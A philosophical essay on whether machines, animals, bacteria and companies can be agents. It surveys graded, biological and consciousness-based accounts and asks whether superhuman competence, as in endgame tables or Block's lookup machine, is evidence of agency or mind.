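Chai and Railton, Dung and Longin all connect the simplest agency with pursuing goals, and none of them requires a self that directs the process. They also agree that a vacuum cleaner can be an agent in a modest sense, though it lacks much of what people have. They disagree about whether agents can be ranked. Longin's levels form a single scale, whereas Dung holds that one system has more agency than another overall only if it is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none. A cat starts its own activities but can't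 plan a month ahead, so on Dung's view there may be no answer to whether it has more agency than a language model agent that can plan that far.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, agrees that agency is not a single yes-or-no property, but sorts it into types instead of degrees. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Three of these are conventional, including the collective, legal, non-human agency of a company, which can own property, sign contracts and sue people. Fourie classes individual, legal, non-human agency as controversial, and thinks it unlikely that any AI system has individual moral agency.

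The typology could help lawyers, who may need to deal with the effects of an AI system's behaviour without first deciding whether the system could deserve blame. It is compatible with the graded accounts, because Fourie's dimensions classify an agent's standing and Dung's describe its abilities. For example, a court can let a company sign contracts without establishing whether the company has beliefs.

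### A calculator and a vacuum cleaner

A pocket calculator and a robot vacuum cleaner compare roughly as follows on the seven capacities of Chai and Railton:

| Capacity | Pocket calculator | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the environment | Stores the numbers that somebody keys in | Maps the room and measures the dust |
| Having goals | None | Brings the dust level down whenever it rises |
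| Attaching expected values to behaviours | None | Little or none in simple models |
| Choosing among behaviours | None, since each sequence of keys has one result | Selects when to clean and which way to turn |
| Planning over time | None | Works out a route, in better models |
| Learning | None | Builds up its map by wandering around |
| Working without outside control | Waits for somebody to press the keys | Starts and stops itself |

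The vacuum cleaner has a low but recognisable profile on this table. The calculator has almost none, and doing harder sums would not raise it. Dung reaches the same conclusion about the calculator more directly. He argues that saying it has the goal of calculating correctly doesn't help anyone predict or explain what it does, because there is no state that it continually seeks out or maintains. A vacuum cleaner that is nudged off course goes back to cleaning the floor, but a calculator does nothing to correct a wrong key press.

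The vacuum cleaner does less well on the conditions in List's account. Suppose it never cleans the hallway because the door was shut when it learned its map. Its owner might say that it believes the hallway is blocked. The map entry passes the difference-making test, since without it the machine would have gone in, and with it the machine would have stayed out even if it had started from another corner. The owner can also describe the machine as having alternatives when she explains why it turned left instead of carrying on. But List credits a system with choice only if explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly better than explaining it in other terms. An engineer can explain the behaviour just as briefly, without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the route planner skips any square marked as occupied. The vacuum cleaner therefore probably fails the condition of intentional agency, though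 a more versatile household robot might pass.

The calculator fails that condition too, but it passes the difference-making test. While it divides 84 by 3, the stored number 84 is a difference-making cause of the 28 on the display. If the calculator had stored another number, it would have displayed a different answer, and if it had stored 84 on another day, it would have displayed 28 again. But nothing in the calculator makes the stored number a belief or an intention. The test therefore can't identify agents on its own. It has to be combined with the condition of intentional agency, which requires that the controlling states be beliefs and goals.

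### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

Critics object that the intentional stance counts too many things as agents. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He answered that this prediction adds nothing, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and invented the beliefs to fit. But a chess player who takes the intentional stance towards a computer learns something she could not easily have found out otherwise.

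Thermostats are harder to rule out as agents. One can predict when the boiler will switch off by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and comes to believe that it is, although an engineer doesn't need to talk this way. Dennett was willing to credit it with very thin beliefs, which are hardly about heat because the same device with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But if engineers let it recognise shivering people, taught it some geography and had it buy its own fuel, its internal states would become so specific to heating rooms that it could not easily do any other job. Dennett saw no "magic moment" in this progression at which real representation begins.

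In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter rule, that an intentional explanation is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. A hungry animal may dig, climb or follow a scent, and different sights and smells prompt each action. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but "it does what it thinks will get it food" does. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so there is no need to mention its beliefs. This improves on Dennett's answer because it excludes the thermostat based on how it works instead of how much the observer knows.

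Another objection, which Dennett attributes to Robert Nozick, concerns the observer's knowledge. Imagine Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict people than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. If beliefs are only a convenience for observers with limited abilities, then from the Martians' point of view people don't have any. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A stockbroker could order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict the exact movements without noticing this. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on their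 choice.

This answer defends Dennett well, but the Martians are a bigger problem for List. He says a chess computer does not really choose its moves, because it can be described simply as a system in which each position leads to a particular next position. He adds that an AI system might qualify if it were too complex to explain this way in practice. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, and the Martians could explain people this way. List can reply that explanations are only evidence, so humans would still be agents even if the Martians failed to recognise it. But then a chess computer might also be an agent, even though people can explain its moves without treating it as one. Dung does count chess engines as minimally goal-directed.

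It would be better to look at how the machine selects its moves. A program that reads its moves from an endgame table does not compare options, but one that searches ahead evaluates positions by how well they serve its aim. List concedes in a footnote that his simpler description may not eliminate choice if stating it requires mentioning the program's objective.

Others doubt that examining a machine's internal organisation would settle whether it is an agent. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) criticises List and Philip Pettit for treating a simple robot as an agent because its program turns its "motivational states" into movements. According to the paper, this explains how the robot moves, but people can attribute beliefs and desires to it only as a metaphor. The objection depends on what the robot's states lack that literal beliefs have. If they lack richer connections with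 other states, better organisation could supply these, and functionalists would agree that the robot is too simple. If they lack feeling, or a commitment to getting things right, the objection needs a separate argument that agents must have that feature.

Realists about internal states must explain what makes those states coherent. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea points out that the intentional stance builds in some coherence, because observers can attribute goals only to behaviour that forms a pattern. But someone who looks for goals inside a machine might find several that undermine one another. Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to have her friends think well of her. If she weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, each choice would undo the last. He argues that agents therefore need mechanisms that keep such trade-offs fairly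 stable, and that the sophistication of these mechanisms is a further dimension of agency.

If Shea is right, ordinary mechanisms can provide the unity of purpose that made the idea of an inner driver attractive, and that unity can be imperfect, as it is in people. This would also give Buddhists and others who deny the self a better way to explain what makes a set of goals belong to one agent.

### Algorithms and alternatives

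Some critics say that a machine's algorithm explains everything it does and leaves nothing for beliefs or goals to explain. List answers that the same reasoning would rule out human agency, because we can also describe a person as a physical system in which neurons send signals. Yet we still accept that people vote for reasons. A description in terms of goals can also be correct, and more informative.

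Dennett illustrated how much more informative it can be to describe people by their beliefs and desires than by their physics. A Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, checking that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, including those in every car that might cause a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who didn't know about beliefs and desires.

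This answers the critics' general claim. It doesn't show that every algorithm also deserves an intentional explanation, and a calculator's does not.

Another objection is that a deterministic program has no alternatives, because its exact state and input allow only one output. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a driverless taxi comes to a junction where both roads lead to the station. If we specify every bit in its memory and every sensor reading, only one turn is possible. If we say only that it is heading for the station and represents both roads as open, either turn is possible, because many exact states fit that description and some lead left while others lead right. List thinks the alternatives relevant to choice are those at the level where we explain the system as an agent. He also denies that choices must be unpredictable. His friends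 know he dislikes alcohol and can predict which drink he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

The appeal to levels is not entirely satisfying. If we say only that somebody has thrown a die, it has six possible results, even if its exact spin determines which number comes up. Yet nobody thinks the die could have chosen differently. List can reply that the die has no beliefs or goals, but then his account of agency rests mainly on beliefs and goals, and the alternative possibilities add little. The appeal to levels would not satisfy Helen Steward either, because she thinks that agents must settle what happens at the time they act.

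This dispute is mainly about free will. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of the professional philosophers believed that free will is compatible with determinism. The causal theory of action doesn't require an agent to have alternatives, so a deterministic program might lack free will and still act.

### Where action begins

Treating agency as a matter of degree can seem to avoid the question of where action begins. Saying that a vacuum cleaner has a low agential profile will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether it cleans the floor on purpose.

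Dung argues that a system without at least minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, because the other dimensions of agency presuppose some goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random might act without help and affect its surroundings, but its independence would serve no purpose. Calculators and tables fail this requirement, while chess engines and all living things, even bacteria, meet it.

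The threshold for agency is lower than most philosophers of action would set it. Bacteria avoid harmful substances, but they do not have reasons for doing so in Anscombe's or Davidson's sense. Requiring agents to reflect on their reasons would set the threshold too high, because a two-year-old can throw a cup on purpose without considering why.

Dung uses Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, which offers a more promising place to draw the line. They hold that a believer's information must be separate enough from its motives to combine with different motives. A woman who knows where the scissors are can use this knowledge whether she wants to cut paper or keep a toddler away from them, whereas a thermostat's temperature reading can only switch the heating on or off.

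Psychologists can test for something similar in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food, making that food unappealing, and seeing whether the rat still presses. It carries on if it presses out of habit, but presses less if it represents what the lever produces and how much it now wants that. Dung suggests that researchers could look for the same difference in AI systems by examining their algorithms or their behaviour.

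Even this line is blurred, because information can be available for two purposes or two thousand. Similarly, nobody can name the day a baby first kicked her blanket off on purpose, though by the age of two she plainly does many things on purpose. A blurred line need not be an evasion, as long as the account lets us say what a borderline case has and lacks. The vacuum cleaner can use its map to plan a route and perhaps to find its charger, but not to decide that the room is too cluttered to be worth cleaning.

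## The view that only living or feeling things can act

Philosophers who emphasise biology think an agent must have something at stake, so that success or failure makes a difference to the agent itself and not only to its owner. Nothing bad happens to a robot vacuum cleaner if the floor stays dirty, and they consider this a better reason to deny that it acts than any gap in its map or plans. Some think the stake is survival. Others think it is feeling, which would probably exclude bacteria and plants as well as machines.

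### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set out the idea of minimal agency that Popa borrows. From what earlier definitions of an agent had in common, they drew three conditions, and they hold that anything that meets all three is an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to decide where it begins and ends.
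- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes how it and its surroundings affect each other.
- Normativity: the system can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all these conditions. Its chemical reactions produce its own parts, including the membrane that encloses them, and the reactions would run down if separated. It swims by rotating its flagella, which work like propellers, and it changes how they rotate as the sugar concentration around it rises or falls. Because it needs sugar to keep the reactions going, reaching sugar is a success and swimming into poison is a failure, whether or not anyone is watching. The bacterium can detect only one quantity that rises and falls, and it doesn't need to represent a goal or even a place.

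Other cases meet only some of the conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but no norm governs them. A kitten kept warm by its mother gets what it needs, but through her activity rather than its own.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state precisely. The agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about what influences what don't settle the matter either, because for most of the way down, a diver and somebody who has fallen off a cliff are in nearly the same physical situation. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use a model in which *S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment:

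*dS/dt* = *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

*dE/dt* = *G<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, because each side affects the other under a set of conditions *Q*. The equation for *p* breaks the symmetry by describing the conditions that the system itself can change during some period *T*. When a diver jumps, her muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state, so the equations don't yet provide a test that anyone could apply mechanically.

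This account rules out an inner driver. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the system as a whole must do the regulating. If one part steered the others by a fixed rule, regardless of what state they were in, it would constrain the system much as something outside the system would.

### Why a chess champion program fails

A chess program can beat every human player and still fail these conditions. It doesn't produce or repair itself. People decide which files and processors belong to it, and people decided that checkmate counts as winning. After a defeat, the program runs exactly as it did before. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises a function fixed by somebody else is not a model of agency, and playing better chess would not change this.

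The account allows norms to come from other people if the individual adopts them and is affected by meeting or breaking them. A human champion also learned from others that checkmate wins, and she survives her defeats, but if she keeps losing, she may lose her confidence and income and eventually give up the game.

Programs that learn weaken the contrast, because the games they lose in training change how they play later. A defender of the view can reply that these changes improve the program's chess but don't help it stay in existence. This is true, but it makes the whole case depend on self-maintenance.

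Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They require an organisation that sustains itself in a way analogous to metabolism, and they suggest that habits could have such an organisation and that robots might help researchers to study it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account as requiring metabolism itself, which would exclude all artificial systems, but their stated view does not support that reading.

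### Burge's swimmers and Steward's spiders

The American philosopher Tyler Burge reaches a similar conclusion about simple organisms without making survival the test. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019) explains and criticises his account. Burge thinks philosophers over-intellectualise agency when they demand beliefs and intentions. What he calls primitive agency requires only that a whole organism behaves in a coordinated, functioning way, and that the behaviour comes from its central behavioural capacities. The organism doesn't have to represent anything. His examples include eating, mating and swimming, including the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled organism covered in beating hairs. He excludes shivering and sneezing, although they are useful and the whole animal does them, because they come from peripheral systems.

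Pollon objects that Burge never explains what the central capacities of a single cell are. If they are something physical that biologists could identify, such as whatever the nucleus controls, then all the cell's behaviour seems to count as action and the contrast with shivering disappears. Pollon argues that if Burge instead adjusts the idea to fit his examples, he needs mental representation after all.

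Pollon proposes that basic agency consists in moving to the best overall place, given several needs that may conflict. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, travels up and down in the water each day, using several senses to balance its needs. This proposal is easier to test than Burge's account, but a driverless taxi also coordinates its parts and balances competing demands as it moves. If the taxi doesn't count as an agent, it must be because the needs it balances are not its own, which brings back the question of what is at stake for it.

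In *Animal Agency*, Helen Steward (2022) discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across the ground. If a child tied strings to its legs and moved them in the same way, the spider would no longer be doing the walking. People can see this difference without deciding whether spiders have beliefs, so Steward thinks a theory of action should explain it without relying on beliefs.

In her 2012 book and an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward argues that an agent settles what happens. The article uses the medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has the power to dissolve in water, but in the right conditions it must dissolve. An agent has the power to do something or not do it, even if everything else stays the same. Instinct makes a cow graze, but may leave the cow to settle where and when. Another of Steward's examples is *Portia*, a jumping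 spider that eats other spiders. Researchers in Australia watched one fail to lure its prey out of a web, disappear for about an hour, reappear on a rock above the web, and swing down on a thread to catch the prey. Instinct gave the spider its goal, but Steward thinks the spider itself settled how to pursue it.

For Steward, being alive is not enough to make something an agent. She doubts that a paramecium is one, because its direction of movement depends on a few factors such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If these factors determine everything it does, it has nothing left to settle, and she says it belongs with robots and self-driving cars.

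*Portia*'s hunt is good evidence of planning, but it isn't evidence that the spider could have done something else in exactly the same circumstances. A complicated enough mechanism might hunt in the same way. Steward acknowledges that she still has to explain how an outcome can be neither determined in advance nor a matter of chance. Without that explanation, anyone who thinks determined behaviour can be action will find little reason in her comparison to exclude machines.

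### Whether survival is the source of every norm

People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker acts on purpose, and she would fail by her own standards if she ate. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that metabolism is only one of the things an agent maintains. A person also maintains a network of habits and commitments by acting on them, and it may break down if she doesn't. The hunger striker would then be preserving who she is while harming her body.

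A hunger striker can plausibly be described as preserving habits rather than a body, but a Pacific salmon that swims upstream to spawn and then dies preserves neither. A biologist would explain the salmon's behavior by reproduction, and if reproduction can also set a norm, self-maintenance is not the only source of norms.

It is also unclear how self-maintenance produces norms at all. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, yet nobody thinks it has failed at anything when it goes out. Defenders can say that the flame, unlike a bacterium, doesn't regulate its exchange with its surroundings. But it isn't obvious why regulation should turn what a system needs to continue into something it ought to achieve. Barandiaran and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

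The account explains well why sugar is good for a bacterium and nothing comparable is good for a calculator, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing else could give a system a standard of its own.

### Machines that must keep themselves going

Many robot vacuum cleaners return to a charger when their batteries run low, so they do a little to keep themselves going. But a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact, and its owner can recharge it a year later, whereas a bacterium that starves falls apart. A robot that had to rebuild its own parts continually or disintegrate would be much closer to meeting the 2009 conditions. If it met them all, being made of metal would be no reason to exclude it.

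Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language model agents in *OpenLife*. They ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks and counted an agent as dead if it used up its budget. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. One agent compiled its essays into a book and sold a single copy for $5. The researchers observed that a model that competently solves a problem somebody sets it is much worse at finding and solving the problems it must deal with to keep running. They don't claim that the agents became self-producing systems like living cells.

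These results show how far the agents were from supporting themselves, but earning more would not have settled the philosophical question. The researchers decided that an empty budget meant death and could change that rule, as they in effect did by introducing the allowance, whereas a bacterium needs sugar whatever anyone decides. Even an agent that earned enough to pay for its computing might not have produced or repaired any of the hardware it ran on.

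*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar objection to calling such systems alive, that they depend on machines and code they didn't make. It replies that people often mistakenly think self-replication requires a thing to build itself entirely from scratch. This is a fair answer, since organisms depend on their surroundings too. But a bacterium makes more of itself from what it takes in, which a language model does not do with electricity.

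Barandiaran, one of the original proponents of the 2009 conditions, has also applied them most directly to language models. In *Transforming Agency* (2024; published in a philosophy journal in 2025), he and Almendros conclude that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", is not an autonomous agent because it is not the product of its own activity, is not directly affected by what it writes, and does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it is not the sustained source of its interactions.

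Barandiaran and Almendros also discuss the memory, planning and tools that engineers add to turn a model into an agent. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. When they wrote, language model agents did far worse than people on tests of long tasks. Their argument didn't depend on the gap, which has since narrowed a great deal.

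The added memory weakens one of their points. An agent in the *OpenLife* experiment rewrote the file that described it to its later sessions, so what it wrote affected what it did next. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that older AI agents kept their beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consulted them together. Language model agents work differently, so it is less clear what makes one of them a single thing over time. Notes can help, but they don't give the agent a need to continue.

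Other researchers disagree. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents as "full-fledged planning agents" because they observe, reflect and plan in ways familiar from everyday psychology. Such agents can meet this functionalist standard without having anything at stake. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) takes an intermediate position, suggesting that an engineered system may need to learn by interacting with the physical world before anyone can establish that it is an agent. It concedes that even this might not be enough to give the system an objective of its own.

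### Seth's case for tying consciousness to life

Some people will think that even the bacterium has nothing at stake. It needs sugar, but if it feels nothing, starving seems to matter to it no more than rusting matters to a car. On this version of the view, agents must be conscious. Steward's idea of an agent includes something similar. According to the blog post *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), her book describes an agent as "a centre of some form of subjectivity".

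The argument against machines then needs two separate claims:

1. Only beings that can feel are agents.
2. AI systems that run on digital computers can't feel.

Whether agents must be able to feel and whether computers will ever feel are separate questions. Someone could think that computers will never feel anything and still count them as agents, or think that agents must feel and expect computers to do so one day.

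The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view close to the claim about computers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He gives four reasons to doubt that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

One of Seth's arguments is that what a brain does is very hard to separate from what it is made of, whereas a program can move from one computer to another. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism, so a silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. Seth also points out that there are processes other than digital computation. Brains work in continuous time, whereas an algorithm is the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years.

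His third reason connects consciousness with staying alive. Seth thinks perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what causes its sensory signals. The brain also guesses about the state of the body, and uses those guesses to keep variables such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they involve a sense that things are going well or badly. Finally, he argues that simulating something doesn't usually create it. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation.

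The link to bodily regulation is the most interesting part of the case because it would explain why feeling and survival go together. But it is a better explanation of the purpose of emotions than of why a regulator without a metabolism could not have them. Neurons that clear waste would be difficult to replace exactly, but that doesn't show that clearing waste contributes to experience. The point about simulation doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is a kind of computation. Seth himself says that he has no knock-down argument, that his is a minority view, and that he might be wrong.

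Even if Seth is right, he has not shown that machines can't act. He distinguishes consciousness, which is about being, from intelligence, which is about doing. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he accepts that AI systems have some of it. Accepting this doesn't commit him to saying that they act for reasons, but it gives no support to the claim that only feeling beings are agents.

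### Acting without noticing

People do many things without being conscious of doing them. Steward thinks that absent-mindedly scratching an itch or fiddling with jewellery is an action, even though the person may neither intend nor want to do it. An experienced driver changes gear while thinking about dinner. If each action required awareness of that action, none of these would count as actions.

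The natural reply is that the driver is a conscious being, even if she isn't conscious of the gear lever. This keeps the requirement but makes it harder to justify. If her awareness contributes nothing to the gear change, defenders of the requirement must explain why a system that changed gear in the same way, but was never aware of anything, would not be acting. One answer is that the gear change serves a journey she cares about. That is a good reason to think her caring matters, but functionalists can reply that it matters because the goal influences her behaviour, not because of how having the goal feels.

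Biologically minded philosophers disagree about whether something must feel in order to act or only be alive, and bacteria make this disagreement hard to avoid. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* treats bacteria and Venus flytraps as agents while denying that agency implies consciousness. This view is incompatible with the claim that only feeling things can act. Anyone who rejects it needs a further argument for why having its survival at stake isn't enough to make something an agent.

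### Companies

Companies seem to act too. They sell factories, break promises and sue one another, but they aren't alive and presumably feel nothing.

One reply is that only the people in a company act, and that "the company sold the factory" is shorthand for what they did. This works better for some cases than others. Suppose a firm will open a shop if most of its three directors think it can afford to and most think there will be enough customers. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks the firm can afford it but doubts there will be enough customers, and Carla expects enough customers but thinks the firm can't afford it. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so under its rules the firm opens the shop, although two of the directors think it shouldn't.

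If companies are agents in their own right, they are a more serious problem for those who require feeling than for Barandiaran and colleagues. A company replaces staff who leave, adjusts its prices to stay in business, and can go bankrupt, so it arguably has its own survival to protect. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009 don't mention being alive, and argues that their approach can be used to show that systems that contain people, but aren't people themselves, are autonomous agents.

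People who think agents must feel can weaken their claim to say that an agent must either feel or have members who do. Companies meet that condition, because every decision a company makes depends on people who care about something. A company run by software with no human involvement would be a better test, but people who require feeling would deny that it acted, and functionalists would say that it could.

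## Whether outperforming humans is evidence of agency or mind

None of the main views of agency requires an agent to be good at anything. A self could direct a clumsy body, and a bacterium that often fails to reach sugar is still swimming towards it. But outperforming people might be evidence that a machine is an agent or has a mind, even if it isn't part of what makes something an agent, much as a fever is evidence of an infection.

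### Descartes and the clock

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes argued that animals' ability to outperform people at certain tasks does not prove that they have minds. He observed that the same animals show no skill at many other tasks. If their skill proved that they had minds, he argued, they would have more reason than any of us and would do better at everything. He thought their uneven performance showed that they had no reason and that the arrangement of their organs produced their behaviour. He compared them to a clock, which is made only of wheels and springs but measures time more accurately than people can.

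Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways to recognise them. First, they could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to them. Second, they would fail at some things, however well they did others. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

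This argument already allows for superhuman machines. A clock ten times as accurate would be no closer to passing either test, because the tests depend on how many different things a machine can do. But the argument also depends on the engineering claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each kind of action, which could turn out to be false.

In 1641 Descartes wrote that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature just as closely as a good one, though it fails to do what the clockmaker wanted. A clock's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it is trying to tell the time.

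### Perfect moves from a list

A chess endgame table is a more impressive example. There are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces on the board, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess. The files take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. In the longest of these endings, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 moves, counting each player's moves separately, before the winner makes a decisive capture.

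Programmers build such tables backwards from checkmate and other known wins, as Lichess' *Op1* explains. A program that uses one only has to look up the position. The same article describes a partial table for eight pieces, which covers a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Black had only one drawing move, a bishop move into the corner. Nobody established this convincingly for about thirty years, but the table now gives the answer at once.

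The programmers' software did all the comparing of moves in advance, so even the least demanding functionalist accounts don't count the table as an agent. AlphaFold can predict protein structures rather than look them up, even for proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory, but it does nothing to bring those structures about. The sponge larva is far less capable but is more plausibly an agent. So a system can be highly competent with little or no agency, and one with little competence can still have some agency.

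### Block's lookup-table machine

The endgame table covers only chess, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table for conversation. He was arguing against an idea that grew out of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the idea by removing the judge, because people are easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Without the judge, the idea is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

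Block's machine has this capacity for an hour at a time, and works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour.
2. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
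3. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers would have thought of it first. He compared it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they stop being evidence of his ability once we know how he does it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He also argued that programmers could in principle list responses to everything a robot might see or hear, because its senses could register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. If he is right, no pattern of behaviour can by itself guarantee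 that a machine is intelligent or, presumably, that it is an agent.

He didn't think intelligent beings must process information as people do, and he denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he wrote, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents did much to produce it.

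*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not the nature of its inner processes, counts against it. For example, the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block had anticipated this objection, and his answer seems fair. A castaway on a desert island can be intelligent without having heard the news, and the programmers could imitate a castaway.

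The machine's size is a more serious problem for applying the argument to real machines. Suppose a user could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns. The machine would need to cover 10<sup>60</sup> conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Chess tables also grow quickly. Adding an eighth piece increases the number of positions almost a hundredfold, to about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece table any time soon.

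This doesn't weaken Block's argument against the definition, which only requires that such a machine be possible in principle. But it supports Descartes's claim that nobody could in practice build a machine with a separate arrangement for every occasion. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must therefore work in some other way, and Block's example doesn't settle whether that way involves intelligence.

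### Storing and remembering

Block mentions another way to sound intelligent without being intelligent. A man with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation that he didn't understand, if a team of philosophers gave him the lines to memorise. He would remember the lines, but it is less clear that a machine remembers what it stores.

Engineers define a device's memory by how many different states it can be in, and *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* gives this definition for the simplest kind of abstract computer. A diary also stores what happened on a holiday, but only its writer remembers the holiday. In 1963 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm proposed that to remember a fact is to know it now because one knew it before. On this account, the record-breaking server remembers its digits of pi only if it once knew them, and adding more disks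 is not evidence that it did.

Rajveer Meena recited his digits on purpose, keeping his place and trying to set a record. The server's far larger total shows only that it stores more. A language model agent that rereads its notes and changes its plan is closer to remembering than the diary or the server, because the stored information guides what it does next. The evidence comes from how the agent uses its notes, and a longer file would not add to that evidence.

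### Competence without comprehension

Dennett called success of this kind "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (2009), he discussed an objection from 1868 by one of Darwin's critics, that on Darwin's theory something could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was exactly what Darwin had discovered about evolution, and that Turing had discovered something similar about calculation. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Dennett recalled that computers used to be people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that one could divide their work into steps so simple that carrying them out takes no understanding.

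Living things also do most of what they do without understanding it. A New York Review of Books discussion of Dennett's work gives the examples of bacteria and trees, which have no comprehension, and the human visual system. People recognise a friend across the street without knowing how they do it.

Dennett's view gives only limited support to people who want to dismiss a machine's achievements as competence without comprehension. He told Big Think that we wrongly treat comprehension as the source of competence, when it is an effect of many competences. If he is right, a calculator's ability to divide doesn't show that it understands numbers, but a machine with enough competences of the right kinds, suitably connected, might understand them. A sceptic who thinks that a machine's competences could never produce comprehension needs a further argument.

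### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks AI has separated acting from being intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), written a few months after ChatGPT's release, he argued that language models work statistically on the form of texts and understand nothing of their content. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to give the obvious answer, Laura. Yet such systems often succeed, and unlike a wave they can learn to do better, so Floridi considers them a new kind of agent. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a later lecture, describes his view that AI systems act effectively without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

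In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier disagrees with Floridi on two grounds. First, she argues that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. It collaborates with an intelligent human, who chooses the prompt, checks the result and corrects it. Second, she thinks Floridi uses "agent" too broadly. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders called a human being an agent insofar as he initiates a change in his environment, and accepted that an earthquake is no different in this respect. Van Lier would reserve the word for beings that things can be "up to", an idea she borrows from Helen Steward. Such beings follow stable patterns but can always depart from them. She leaves open whether language models qualify.

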